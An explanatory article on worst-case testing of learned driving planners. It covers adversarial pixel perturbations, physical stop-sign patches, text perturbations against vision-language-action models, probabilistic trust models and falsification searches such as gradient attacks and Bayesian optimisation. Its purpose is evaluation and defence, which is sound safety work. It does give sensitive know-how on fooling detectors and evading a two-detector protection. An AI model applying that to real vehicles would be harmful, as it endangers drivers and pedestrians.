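# Worst-case evaluation of learned driving planners under adversarial inputs

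## What is a learned driving planner, and how can an adversary influence it?

An automated vehicle's planner decides many times a second where to steer and how fast to go. In a learned driving planner, this decision depends on machine learning. In some vehicles a neural network picks the path, and in others a conventional planner acts on what a neural network has found in the camera images. Both designs are open to a known weakness of neural networks, the adversarial example, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines as an input designed to force a machine learning system into erroneous output. Worst-case evaluation searches for such inputs, and for hostile traffic, and assesses how hard they are to find.

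### From camera to brakes

The traditional design is a chain of separate modules. In the version described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), perception finds objects and estimates their positions and speeds, and prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. Planning produces a trajectory, and control turns that trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

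When a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, a detector (a learned model that finds and labels objects) looks for the sign in each camera frame. Detectors sometimes miss objects, so a tracker smooths the detector's output over time. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2023) describes the usual rule, in which the tracker starts following an object after H consecutive detections and drops it after R consecutive misses. In Baidu's Apollo, an industry-grade driving system, H is 4 and R is 6. The planner works from the tracked objects. If they include a stop sign, it plans a stop at the line, and the controller applies the brakes.

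Stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. At 30 miles per hour (13.4 m/s), a car braking at 6.0 m/s², which Wang and colleagues take as the vehicle's maximum, needs about 15 m to stop. At their gentler 3.4 m/s², it needs about 26 m. The tracker must therefore be tracking the sign by the time the car is about 15 m from the stop line.

A single missed frame does not make the tracker drop the sign. At 20 frames a second the car covers about 0.67 m between frames, so the six consecutive misses that delete the sign from an Apollo-style tracker span about 4 m of road. A tracker that requires 40 misses would keep the sign for about 27 m. An adversary must either sustain the misses for that long or prevent the tracker from getting its first run of detections.

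A detection error is therefore different from a driving error. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) call a misclassification a model-level failure and reserve "system-level failure" for a departure of the whole vehicle from its functional or safety requirements. The requirement in the example, that the car stop before the line, is a safety property, meaning a precise condition on the vehicle's true behaviour over time. It depends on where the car actually is, regardless of what its software estimates.

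### End-to-end planners

Guan, Liu and colleagues point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that, in a modular chain, engineers may tune the perception module for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and the prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. An end-to-end planner replaces the chain with a single learned model that maps sensor data, mainly camera images, to a planned trajectory.

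Early end-to-end systems mapped camera images directly to a steering angle. Many current ones have internal structure, such as a bird's-eye-view map of the scene or a set of object descriptions. Guan and colleagues still count them as end-to-end because training ties all of this structure to the final driving task. The output is now usually a series of waypoints, which a controller follows.

What happens at the stop sign depends on how the model arrives at its waypoints. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, find one procedure in two recent families of planner, DiffusionDrive and GTRS:

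1. A network encodes the camera images into a bird's-eye-view map of features.
2. The planner calls up a fixed set of candidate trajectories, the same set whatever the cameras show. In the GTRS planners it runs to thousands.
3. One or more learned scoring heads give each candidate a score, using the features.
4. The candidate with the highest score becomes the plan.
5. No separate check of geometry or vehicle dynamics follows.

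Suppose one candidate trajectory brakes to a halt at the line and another continues at 30 mph. The car stops if the braking candidate scores higher. To prevent the stop, an adversary only has to make the other candidate score higher, and Bouzidi and colleagues argue that the difference between scores in these planners is often small. The adversary doesn't have to make the system lose track of the sign, because this planner has no separate tracker that records whether a sign is present. Other end-to-end planners predict a trajectory directly. If a planner had an independent safety check after step 4, the adversary would have to get past that too.

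Some recent models, called vision-language-action models, also take text as input. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) studies NVIDIA's Alpamayo family, which takes camera images and a written instruction and returns a trajectory with a short piece of reasoning, such as slowing down to keep a distance from the car in front. The instruction gives an adversary another input to tamper with.

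### What an adversary can change

A disturbance is any change an adversary makes to the scene or to the system's inputs that can be described by a set of parameters. For a tampered stop sign, the parameters might be the strength of a printed pattern and the sign's height and tilt.

Digital disturbances alter data on its way to the model. Bouzidi and colleagues assume an attacker who intercepts the camera feed and adds a small perturbation δ to the pixel values, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so that no value changes by more than ε. If ε is 8/255, a pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 changes by at most 8. For text, Teymoorianfard and colleagues allow changed capitals, scrambled words and character-level noise, as long as the changes preserve the meaning and add no new instructions. Faulty speech recognition can garble a command in much the same way without an adversary.

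Small pixel changes are a somewhat artificial threat, because an attacker who already controls the camera feed could probably do worse. Carlini and colleagues concede that bounds on pixel changes match real threats poorly, but defend testing with them as useful because a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Passing such a test does not show that a model would withstand realistic changes.

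Physical disturbances change the world in front of the camera. The adversary sticks a patch on a sign or repaints a vehicle and cannot adjust it afterwards, so the same pattern must work from every relevant distance and angle, in whatever light there is. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates these invasive attacks from ones that work at a distance with a projector, laser or flashlight. A rarer kind of attack, between digital and physical, interferes with the sensor hardware. *AD²* (2026) lists acoustic and electromagnetic interference, which corrupts the image the planner receives without altering the software or the scene.

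Other road users can make a planner fail without deceiving it. When a car cuts in or a lead vehicle brakes hard, the planner may see everything correctly and still choose badly. Testing a planner with such a manoeuvre is informative only if some feasible response would have kept the car safe. If a van pulls out of a side road 10 m ahead and stops across the lane, a car that needs 15 m to stop will hit it unless there is room to swerve, however good its planner is. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call a failure of this sort a false rejection, and argue that most critical-scenario methods generate situations that the tested vehicle could not handle.

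Fog, glare and motion blur can cause the same errors as a doctored sign, but nobody chooses them, which greatly affects how to count them. Poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, is a separate problem because the disturbances above all act on a model that has finished training.

### What an adversary knows

In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the model's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes the training data and architecture in that knowledge, and says the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against worst-case adversaries. In a black-box attack, the adversary can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for example when the adversary knows the architecture but not the trained parameters.

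There are two reasons to consider white-box adversaries, even though white-box access sounds far-fetched for a car on the street and NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical. First, security engineers have long assumed that the design of a protection will leak (Kerckhoffs' principle). Carlini and colleagues apply this principle here, noting that robustness against an adversary who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, but not the reverse. Second, the knowledge may be easy to get. In *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022), the adversary cannot touch the vehicle's data and can only put up a physical sign, yet has white-box knowledge of the detector because anyone can download it. A test therefore has to state separately what the adversary knows and what the adversary can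 reach.

"Black box" has a second, somewhat confusing use in this literature. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any system too complex to reason about explicitly. A manufacturer that has every parameter of a large network may still test it as a black box, because reading the parameters doesn't help.

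### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test uses recorded data. The model receives a frame, outputs a plan and gets a score, but its actions "do not affect future states" (*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026), so the next recorded frame is the same whatever it planned. A common score is average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned positions and those of the human who drove the recorded route.

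In the recording, the human driver brakes at the stop sign. If the planner misses the sign at 20 m and plans to drive on, it loses some points for that frame, but the next frame starts from the recorded car, which is already slowing. A worse problem is that many models take the car's own speed as an input. Because that speed is falling in the recording, a model can predict a stop without detecting any sign. *LaWanle* (2026) and Guan and colleagues both warn that displacement scores can reward this shortcut. An adversarial test could then rate a doctored sign as harmless only because the model predicted the stop from the recorded speed.

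In a closed-loop test, a simulator or a real vehicle carries out each plan, and the next images come from wherever the car has ended up. If the planner brakes late, the next images show the car closer to the line and still moving fast. The planner can also recover, so an error that looks alarming in one frame may have no lasting effect on the drive. The drawbacks of closed-loop simulation include heavy computation and images that differ from real ones. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, is a compromise. It scores plans on real recordings, using measures such as collisions and progress, but the surrounding traffic does not react, and the model never receives images that result from its own plan.

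The requirement "stop before the line" applies to a whole drive, so only a closed-loop test can show directly that a car has broken it. An open-loop test can show that a plan would have been bad.

### Average, natural and worst-case questions

One can ask how well a planner performs on average, how often it fails in natural traffic, or how well it performs under the worst condition within a stated set. People tend to use the word "safe" for all three, and notation from Corso and colleagues helps to distinguish them. Let x be a disturbance, or a sequence of disturbances over a drive, f(x) the resulting sequence of states, ψ the safety property, and p(x) the likelihood of x in the real environment.

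| Question | What the tester computes |
|---|---|
| How does the system do on average? | The mean of a driving score over f(x), with x weighted by p(x) |
| How often does it fail in natural traffic? | The probability that f(x) violates ψ, with x weighted by p(x) |
| What is the worst condition within a stated set? | The x in the set X that brings f(x) closest to violating ψ, or furthest past it |

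Only the top two rows take likelihood into account. A condition that occurs once in a billion drives barely changes an average or a failure rate, but it matters as much as any other condition in the worst-case question if it belongs to X. The worst-case result therefore depends on what X contains. An adversary without limits could rewrite the planner's software, and no planner would pass.

Random sampling works reasonably well for the first two questions but is nearly useless for the third. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. The tester will almost certainly see no failures, just as with a system that never fails. Finding the failure takes a search guided towards failures, which engineers call falsification.

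Such a rare failure may matter little in natural traffic. But Molina-Markham and colleagues point out that adversaries act strategically, so an effective disturbance is no longer a rare corner case once somebody has discovered it. Suppose that a particular pattern of marks on a stop sign, at a particular tilt, makes a planner drive through, and that wear and weather produce this combination once in a billion approaches. Somebody who works out the combination can print it and mount it at a busy junction. Every passing car with the same software then encounters it, and p(x) is no longer relevant. The adversary's control is still limited. If the failure also needs low sun and a wet road, which the adversary can't control, the sign will work only on some days.

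Carlini and colleagues remark that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. They also give an argument for worst-case testing that doesn't depend on real attackers: if a powerful adversary tries to make the system misbehave and fails, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't make it misbehave either.

A disturbance's natural rarity offers little protection against an adversary who is looking for it, so public safety depends on how much effort the search takes. Molina-Markham and colleagues propose measuring that effort. A fixed list of test cases cannot measure it, because an adversary can look beyond the list and will search for conditions that defeat the particular protection in the car.

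## How are the threat and the behaviour to be protected written as a probabilistic model?

To measure an adversary's effort, we must first state what the adversary may do, how the protection responds and what counts as success. Molina-Markham and colleagues at MITRE, a US research organisation, write these statements as a probabilistic trust model, which is a program that makes random choices and so assigns a probability to each way a drive could go. Their tool, PARAPET, combines such models with a driving simulator.

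### The four parts of a trust model

The adversarial model describes the threat. It contains a prior distribution over disturbances (how plausible each one is before any test), their probable effects on the sensor readings, and the limits on the adversary, including whether the adversary knows how the protection works. For example, it might allow the adversary to print a pattern on a stop sign and mount the sign crookedly, but not to change its octagonal shape.

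The protection model describes what the protection does and the assumptions it relies on. Active protections alter the data, for example by cleaning up an image before the detector receives it, while passive ones look for tampering. MITRE's stop-sign protection, whose tests a later section describes, is passive and compares the outputs of two detectors with each other and with a map of where stop signs should be. Its designers assumed that without an adversary the detectors' outputs are correlated as they were in simulations of ordinary drives, and that with an adversary every degree of correlation is equally likely.

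The car's only information about its surroundings comes from readings that an adversary, and then a protection, may have altered. The trust inference model uses those readings to infer the probability that the planner will behave validly. It has to account for the consequences of an error as well as the error itself. For example, at 30 mph, missing a sign matters little when the sign is 60 m away but a great deal when it is 15 m away.

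Assurance metrics summarise these probabilities. One is the objective function, the score that a search optimises. Another estimates how hard it is to find an effective disturbance, based on how much of the space of possible disturbances a search has covered. Molina-Markham and colleagues leave the coverage measures to future work, so the part of the framework closest to their main question is the least developed.

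Two of the MITRE researchers had earlier built a trust engine for satellite navigation. In Inside GNSS's *Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Trust Inference Engine*, they describe an attack on a stationary receiver during which its estimated position moved abnormally little. A simpler alarm, triggered when a reading crossed a threshold, would have missed this attack if it was set to catch large jumps. Their monitor instead computed how probable the recent movements were under normal conditions, and abnormally small movements are improbable too.

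### A generative program and its traces

A generative program is ordinary code in which some lines draw a random value from a stated distribution. Gen, which Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues presented in *Gen* (2018), is one language for writing such programs. The program below covers a single camera frame and uses simplified notation and invented numbers. "Split" means that one detector sees the stop sign and the other misses it.

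```
attack ~ bernoulli(0.01)
if attack
    split ~ bernoulli(0.25)
else
    split ~ bernoulli(0.04)
```

The sign ~ means "draw at random", and bernoulli(0.01) returns "yes" 1% of the time. So the prior probability of an attack is 1%, and a split happens in 25% of frames with an attack and 4% of frames without one.

Each run leaves a trace, which records the value of every random choice. A trace also has a weight. To compute it, as Zaiser, Czenszak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs*, one steps through the program, looks up the recorded value at each random choice, and multiplies a running total by that value's probability. This program has only four possible traces:

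| Attack | Split | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 |
| yes | no | 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075 |
| no | yes | 0.99 × 0.04 = 0.0396 |
| no | no | 0.99 × 0.96 = 0.9504 |

Suppose the car observes a split. Conditioning on that observation means discarding the two traces without a split and comparing the weights of the other two. The posterior probability of an attack is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0396), or about 6%. Splits are six times as common under attack, but attacks are so rare that most splits still occur without one.

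A realistic program makes random choices for lighting, sign position and dozens of frames, so it has too many traces to list, and Gen samples them instead. The user fixes the observed choices, the program draws the rest, and each trace gets the weight p/q, where p is the probability of the whole trace under the model and q is the probability with which the sampler proposed it. In the example, one would fix the split and draw "attack" from its prior. Of 10,000 runs, about 100 would contain an attack and have a weight of 0.25 each, totalling 25. The other 9,900 would have a weight of 0.04 each, totalling 396. The weighted share of runs with an attack is 25/421, or about 6%, as before.

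Sampled answers can be wrong because of too few samples or a bug. Zaiser and colleagues show Gen returning a wrong posterior for a simple mixture of two distributions because of a fault in the code that updates a weight after a small change to a trace. Such faults can make inference fail silently, so it seems wise to check a trust model on cases small enough to work out by hand.

### Evidence from several frames

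Suppose three frames in a row show a split. If the frames are independent given whether there is an attack, each multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.25/0.04 = 6.25. The odds start at 1 to 99, so the probability of an attack is 28% after two frames and 71% after three. *Combating False Reports for Secure Networked Control in Smart Grid* (2010) similarly multiplies probabilities over time to decide which sensor in a power grid is sending false reports, but notes that the approximation "is not rigorous".

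Consecutive camera frames are far from independent. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, the car moves only about 1.3 m between the first frame and the third, so the three images are almost identical. If an overhanging branch made one detector miss the sign in the first frame, the branch is still there in the next two. Suppose that after one split, the next frame also splits 70% of the time without an attack and 90% of the time with one. The second and third frames then multiply the odds of an attack by only 9/7 each, and the posterior probability of an attack after three frames is about 9%. A protection that assumed independence and alerted the driver above 50% would raise a false alarm at every such branch.

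The remedy is to include the common cause in the program, for instance as a random choice called "branch" that the program makes once per approach and applies to every frame. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), who study networks of vehicles and sensors that share data, treat trust as a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes over time and produces the observations, so trust in a source can rise and fall as data comes in. Such a model doesn't solve the problem with the branch unless the branch is part of the hidden state, because a standard hidden Markov model treats the observations as independent given that state.

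If the two detectors were trained on similar photographs, they may miss the same signs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The MITRE protection at least measures how the detectors' outputs correlate in ordinary simulated drives instead of assuming they are independent.

### The safety property and its margin

The model needs a safety property concerning the car's true position and speed, because a high probability of attack does not by itself show that the car is in danger. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, write the German stop-sign rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. Before the car passes the stop line at a stop sign, if no working traffic light controls the junction, it must have stood still (at most 0.1 m/s) for 3 seconds with the line less than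 1 m ahead.

This rule doesn't refer to detectors, so a fooled detector cannot make a bad drive look good. But a tester who adopts the legal rule unchanged will find many "failures" that human drivers commit daily. In recordings from two intersections, only about 90% of vehicles complied, even though most never passed a stop sign. The offenders typically rolled through slowly, or stopped on or just past the line.

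A rule of this kind gives only a pass or a fail, which does little to guide a search. Cars that stop 10 cm and 50 cm before the line both pass, though the first came closer to overrunning it. Signal temporal logic, a version of the notation for continuous quantities, adds a margin called robustness. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives the standard definition. The robustness of an elementary condition g ≥ 0 is the value of g. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum. The property holds if the result is positive, and the car has violated it if the result is negative.

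Take a simplified stop rule. At some moment within T seconds, the car must be short of the line (d ≥ 0, where d is the distance from the front bumper to the line) and almost stationary (0.1 − v ≥ 0, where v is the speed in m/s). Its robustness is

ρ = max over t of min( d(t), 0.1 − v(t) ).

| Drive | ρ |
|---|---|
| Halts 1.5 m before the line | +0.1 |
| Halts 0.3 m past the line | about −0.3 |
| Slows to 0.5 m/s and rolls across | −0.4 |
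| Crosses at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) | −13.3 |

The formula orders the failures sensibly, and a search could use that ordering to move from a rolling stop towards a full-speed crossing. It scores the passing drives less well. A car that halts 10 cm before the line gets +0.1, and so does one that halts 5 m before it, because the speed term can never exceed 0.1. The formula mixes metres with metres per second, and the result depends on which term is smaller. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate robustness. Rescaling the variables requires knowing their ranges.

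The simplified rule also has a loophole, since a car that halts in a queue 40 m back and then drives straight over the line passes. The 1 m condition in the German formalisation closes it, but also fails a car that halts 2 m short and then drives on.

Chang and colleagues met a similar difficulty with the rule that a car must stay on the drivable area. They first measured the violation by how much of the car's outline lay outside that area. Once the whole car had left the road, this measure stopped growing however far away the car went, so they added a term for distance. For the gap to other vehicles, they found that scoring only the worst moment can rank drives differently from adding up all the violations. Defining a margin therefore involves judging which failures are worse, and that judgement affects which failures a search looks for.

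### When does a disturbance count as a counterexample?

In the definition that Corso and colleagues give, the objective function c and its threshold τ satisfy

c(x) < τ exactly when the drive that follows from x violates ψ.

Each disturbance x leads to one drive, which is either a violation or not. If c is the robustness, τ is zero. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, use robustness this way to test learned controllers on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, but they allow for noise in each measurement.

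Molina-Markham and colleagues object that the same disturbance can lead to different drives. Camera noise, other traffic and the planner's own actions vary from run to run. Their objective therefore satisfies

c(x) < τ exactly when P(the drive violates ψ | x) > q,

where q is a level the tester chooses. Suppose a doctored sign makes the car run the line in 30 out of 100 simulated approaches. If q is 10%, the sign is a counterexample, and if q is 50%, it isn't. When the simulator holds everything fixed except x, the probability is either 0 or 1 and the two definitions agree.

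One observed crash is therefore "neither sufficient nor necessary" to show that a disturbance is effective. It isn't sufficient because something else may have caused the crash. For example, the sun may have been so low that the car would have missed a clean sign too, which the tester can check by repeating the run with the same sun and an untouched sign. A crash isn't necessary because a disturbance can be dangerous without causing one in a particular run. With the 30% sign, three approaches in a row will all end safely about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The car may also stop for an unrelated reason, such as a queue at the junction, even though neither detector found the sign. PARAPET can still give such a drive a bad score because it uses the recorded sensor readings to estimate how probable a violation was.

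This better describes what a tester wants to know, but it is harder to audit. A tester can check directly whether a simulated car crossed a line, while the estimated probability that it crossed depends on the trust inference model, so two testers with different models could score the same drive differently. A reported counterexample means little without q and the model's assumptions.

### Threats defined by a bound on pixel change

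Much research on image classifiers defines the threat only by the pixel bound ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, without probabilities. A classifier is robust on an image if no perturbation δ within the bound changes its output, so all perturbations within the bound count equally and larger ones are ignored.

Defining the threat by a single number lets anyone reproduce it, and for some models one can prove that no perturbation within a bound works. Molina-Markham and colleagues mention denoised smoothing, which gives such a guarantee for image classifiers and which they were trying to adapt to a stop-sign detector. Their preliminary results suggested that it reduced the detector's accuracy by an amount that varied with the settings.

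For a roadside sign, though, the pixel bound excludes realistic changes and allows unrealistic ones. Tilting the sign by 20° changes pixels near its edge from red to sky, which can easily shift their values by 100, far outside a bound of 8. A small black sticker on the white lettering also exceeds the bound. Yet the bound allows countless faint patterns that no printer could reproduce and no camera would pick up from every distance. A generative program starts from physical quantities such as tilt and print strength, and the simulator computes the resulting pixels. The program can also include the planner and the safety property, whereas a pixel bound normally comes with a requirement on the output of one model.

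The two approaches are more alike than this suggests. One can write a pixel bound as a generative program that draws δ uniformly from within the bound. A generative program can also exclude disturbances as completely as a pixel bound does. If it never tilts the sign by more than 25°, a tilt of 40° has zero probability, however the program distributes probability over the smaller tilts.

### Can a strategic adversary have a prior?

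Engineers can justify a prior of 1% for a dirty lens by counting how often lenses are dirty. Nobody has comparable records of doctored stop signs, and an adversary could make any such records useless by changing tactics. This raises the question of what a probability distribution over an adversary's actions could mean.

The objection matters little for the probability that an attack is present. Three independent splits multiply the odds of an attack by 244 whatever the prior is, giving posteriors of about 20%, 71% and 96% for priors of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. With a prior of 1%, a protection that alerts above 50% does so only when the evidence is at least 99 times as probable under attack as without one. Its designer has to set some such level anyway and accept either more missed attacks or more needless alarms. Writing the level down as a prior lets other people dispute it and try different values.

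Falsification doesn't need a likelihood for disturbances, since the tester puts the disturbance into the scene and finds out whether the car stops. Corso and colleagues explain that a likelihood is needed only to find the most likely failure or the overall probability of failure. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, where they test collision avoidance on ships.

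The objection is stronger against the prior over disturbances. Molina-Markham and colleagues propose estimating a disturbance's risk by combining its prior probability with the probability that it causes faults. If the prior represents how often a disturbance occurs naturally, a rare but devastating pattern gets a low risk estimate, which is the mistake they warn against. The prior is easier to defend if it measures how well a disturbance suits the adversary. In their stop-sign example, the objective favours disturbances that people are less likely to notice, which an adversary has good reason to prefer.

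The 25% is the least reliable number in the small program because it depends on how the adversary behaves. An adversary who knows that the protection compares two detectors will look for a pattern that fools both. Suppose that with such a pattern only 1% of frames show a split, fewer than in ordinary traffic. A split is then evidence against an attack, and the correct probability of an attack falls from 1% to about 0.25%. The protection still assumes 25%, so it raises its estimate to 6%. *Combating False Reports for Secure Networked Control in Smart Grid* identifies the unknown attack strategy as the main difficulty in computing such probabilities.

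Designers can allow for uncertainty about the attack in several ways. The MITRE protection uses a uniform distribution over the detectors' correlation under attack. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) fits its distributions to real recordings of GPS spoofing and uses the stealthiest class of attack as its reference point. Both choices are reasonable, but a future attack may not match either set of assumptions.

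The approach is workable for evaluation because the search doesn't have to share the protection's assumptions. It can try patterns that fool both detectors, and the tester can check the simulator's record of the car's true position to see whether the car ran the line, regardless of the probabilities the protection computed. This safeguard fails if the tester computes the objective from the same mistaken probabilities as the alarm. A pattern that gets past the alarm may then also be scored as harmless, and the search will pass over it. The objective should therefore use the true positions and speeds wherever the simulator provides them.

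## How does a search for an unsafe condition work?

Corso and colleagues treat falsification, the search for a counterexample, as a minimisation problem:

x* = argmin c(x), over all x in X.

Here X is the set of allowed disturbances and c is the objective function. Once the search finds an x with c(x) below the threshold τ, the tester can stop or continue towards the worst failure. To find the most likely failure instead, Corso and colleagues change the score of each counterexample to −p(x), so that minimising further leads to more probable failures.

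Each evaluation of c(x) requires at least one simulated drive, or many if the tester has to estimate the probability of a violation. If a doctored sign makes the car run the line 30% of the time, 20 simulated approaches give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A search limited to 1,000 simulations can make only 50 evaluations at that precision.

The objective usually has many local minima. A sign might be dangerous at a tilt of 15° and, for an unrelated reason, when it hangs unusually low. A search that only moves downhill will find whichever failure is nearer to its starting point. The search also gets harder as the number of parameters grows. A doctored sign needs only a few numbers, but a disturbance that changes during the drive needs new ones at every time step. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang,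 Schlichting and colleagues (2025) disturb four sensor readings at each of 23 steps, which makes 92 numbers. Trying every combination of just two values for each would take about 5 × 10²⁷ drives.

### Random sampling and gradient steps

Random sampling needs no tuning, works with any number of parameters and can run on as many computers as the tester has. It also finds failures in proportion to how often they occur under the model, so it needs many simulations to find rare ones. In one of their four intersection scenarios, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues needed 707 million random simulations to collect 1,028 collisions, about 690,000 per collision.

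At the other extreme is projected gradient descent, the standard white-box attack on neural networks. It requires a differentiable objective, meaning one whose slope with respect to each parameter the adversary can calculate. Each step is

x ← Π( x − η · sign(∇c(x)) ),

where ∇c(x) is the list of slopes, η is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns any value that has left X to the nearest allowed one. Take a pixel bound of 8 and a step of 2. After four steps in the same direction, a pixel value has changed by 8. A fifth step would take it to 10, and the projection brings it back to 8.

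The method is efficient because one backward pass through a network computes every slope at once. A 1920 × 1080 colour image has about 6.2 million values, and a single step adjusts them all. An adversary who can see only the scores would have to change each value slightly, one at a time, to get the same information.

A complete drive is rarely differentiable, though. A tracker that drops a sign after six consecutive misses behaves the same after five misses as after none, so the slope of the driving outcome is zero almost everywhere. The adversary can instead minimise a substitute, such as the detector's confidence that a sign is present, and then simulate the drive to check whether the car still stops. The robustness score also has kinks, where it isn't differentiable, because it takes minimums and maximums over time. Corso and colleagues mention smooth approximations, but these help only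 if the tester can differentiate the rest of the system.

When slopes are unavailable, a tester can use a method that needs only the score. Evolutionary methods simulate a population of disturbances, keep the most dangerous and produce variations on them. One such method, CMA-ES, draws each round's population from a bell-shaped distribution, then refits the distribution's centre and spread to the most dangerous candidates.

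### Bayesian optimisation, step by step

Evolutionary methods make little use of what earlier simulations revealed about the shape of the objective. Bayesian optimisation uses every result so far to choose the next simulation. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, recommends it for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate and have fewer than 20 parameters, and it tolerates noise. A doctored sign with a handful of parameters fits that description well. The procedure is as follows:

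1. Simulate a few disturbances spread across X.
2. Fit a surrogate, a cheap statistical model of c. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction m(x) and an uncertainty s(x) for every disturbance, including those not yet simulated.
3. Calculate how much each candidate would be expected to improve on the lowest score so far.
4. Simulate the candidate with the largest expected improvement.
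5. Add the result, refit the surrogate and return to step 3 until the budget runs out or a counterexample turns up.

The Gaussian process assumes that similar disturbances have similar scores. A kernel k(x, x′) states how strongly the scores at two disturbances vary together. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, give the standard formulas, which read as follows once one adds a constant m₀ for the score expected before any simulation:

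m(x) = m₀ + **k**(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (**y** − m₀)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **k**(x)

The vector **y** holds the scores so far, K holds the kernel values between the disturbances already simulated, and **k**(x) holds the kernel values between those disturbances and the candidate. I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the variance of the simulation noise. The prediction stays close to the observed score near a simulated disturbance, where the uncertainty shrinks, and returns to m₀ far from all of them.

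If c* is the lowest score so far, the improvement from a new simulation is c* − c(x) when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its expected value has a closed form, which *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) states for minimisation:

EI(x) = (c* − m)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (c* − m)/s.

Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density. The first term favors low predictions, and the second favors uncertain ones.

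For an invented example, let x be the tilt of a doctored stop sign, from 0° to 30°, and let c be the distance in metres from the car's bumper to the line when the car stops, negative if it stops past the line. The tester expects c to be about 1 m, give or take 1 m, and uses the kernel exp(−d²/72), where d is the difference in tilt in degrees. The correlation between scores is then 0.71 for tilts 5° apart and 0.25 for tilts 10° apart. Two initial simulations, which have no noise, give 1.6 m at 0° and 0.8 m at 30°, so c* is 0.8.

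At a tilt of 20°, the surrogate predicts 0.95 m with an uncertainty of 0.97 m. That makes z = (0.8 − 0.95)/0.97 ≈ −0.16, so the expected improvement (EI) is about −0.15 × 0.44 + 0.97 × 0.39 ≈ 0.31 m. The table gives the prediction, uncertainty and EI in metres for tilts in steps of 5°.

| Tilt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 1.42 ± 0.71, EI 0.07 | 1.40 ± 0.71, EI 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.65, EI 0.00 |
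| 10° | 1.15 ± 0.97, EI 0.24 | 0.98 ± 0.93, EI 0.13 | −0.02 ± 0.57, EI 0.09 |
| 15° | 1.02 ± 1.00, EI 0.30 | 0.53 ± 0.69, EI 0.18 | simulated: −0.4 |
| 20° | 0.95 ± 0.97, EI 0.31 | simulated: 0.3 | simulated: 0.3 |
| 25° | 0.86 ± 0.71, EI 0.25 | 0.49 ± 0.45, EI 0.10 | 0.83 ± 0.37, EI 0.00 |

In round 1 the tester simulates 20°, and the car stops 0.3 m before the line. In round 2 the lowest prediction is at 25°, but that tilt lies between two simulated ones, so its prediction is less uncertain. The search picks 15° instead, and in this fourth simulation the car stops 0.4 m past the line, which is a counterexample.

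If the tester wants the worst tilt, round 3 tests 10°, right next to the failure. Candidates further away score almost zero, so a second failure in a narrow range around 3° would probably go unnoticed for a while. Yancosek and Baheri (2024), in *BEACON*, describe this tendency of Bayesian optimisation to concentrate too narrowly. They combine it with CMA-ES by running Bayesian optimisation inside a search zone and using the best results to place the next zone. They report that the hybrid finds a higher percentage of counterexamples than Bayesian optimisation alone and needs far fewer simulations than CMA-ES.

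When expected improvement is near zero for almost every candidate, rounding errors make the candidates hard to rank. *Joint Parameter and State-Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) addresses this by computing the logarithm of expected improvement. If the simulations are noisy, c* may be due to chance, and Frazier gives a version of expected improvement that accounts for the noise. Corso and colleagues add that Gaussian processes scale badly to many parameters and many samples.

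### Using cheap simulations first

Multi-fidelity search uses both a detailed simulator and a simpler one. The detailed simulator renders camera images and models tyres and suspension, and can take minutes per drive. The simpler one gives the planner the true positions of other vehicles, and is faster but less reliable.

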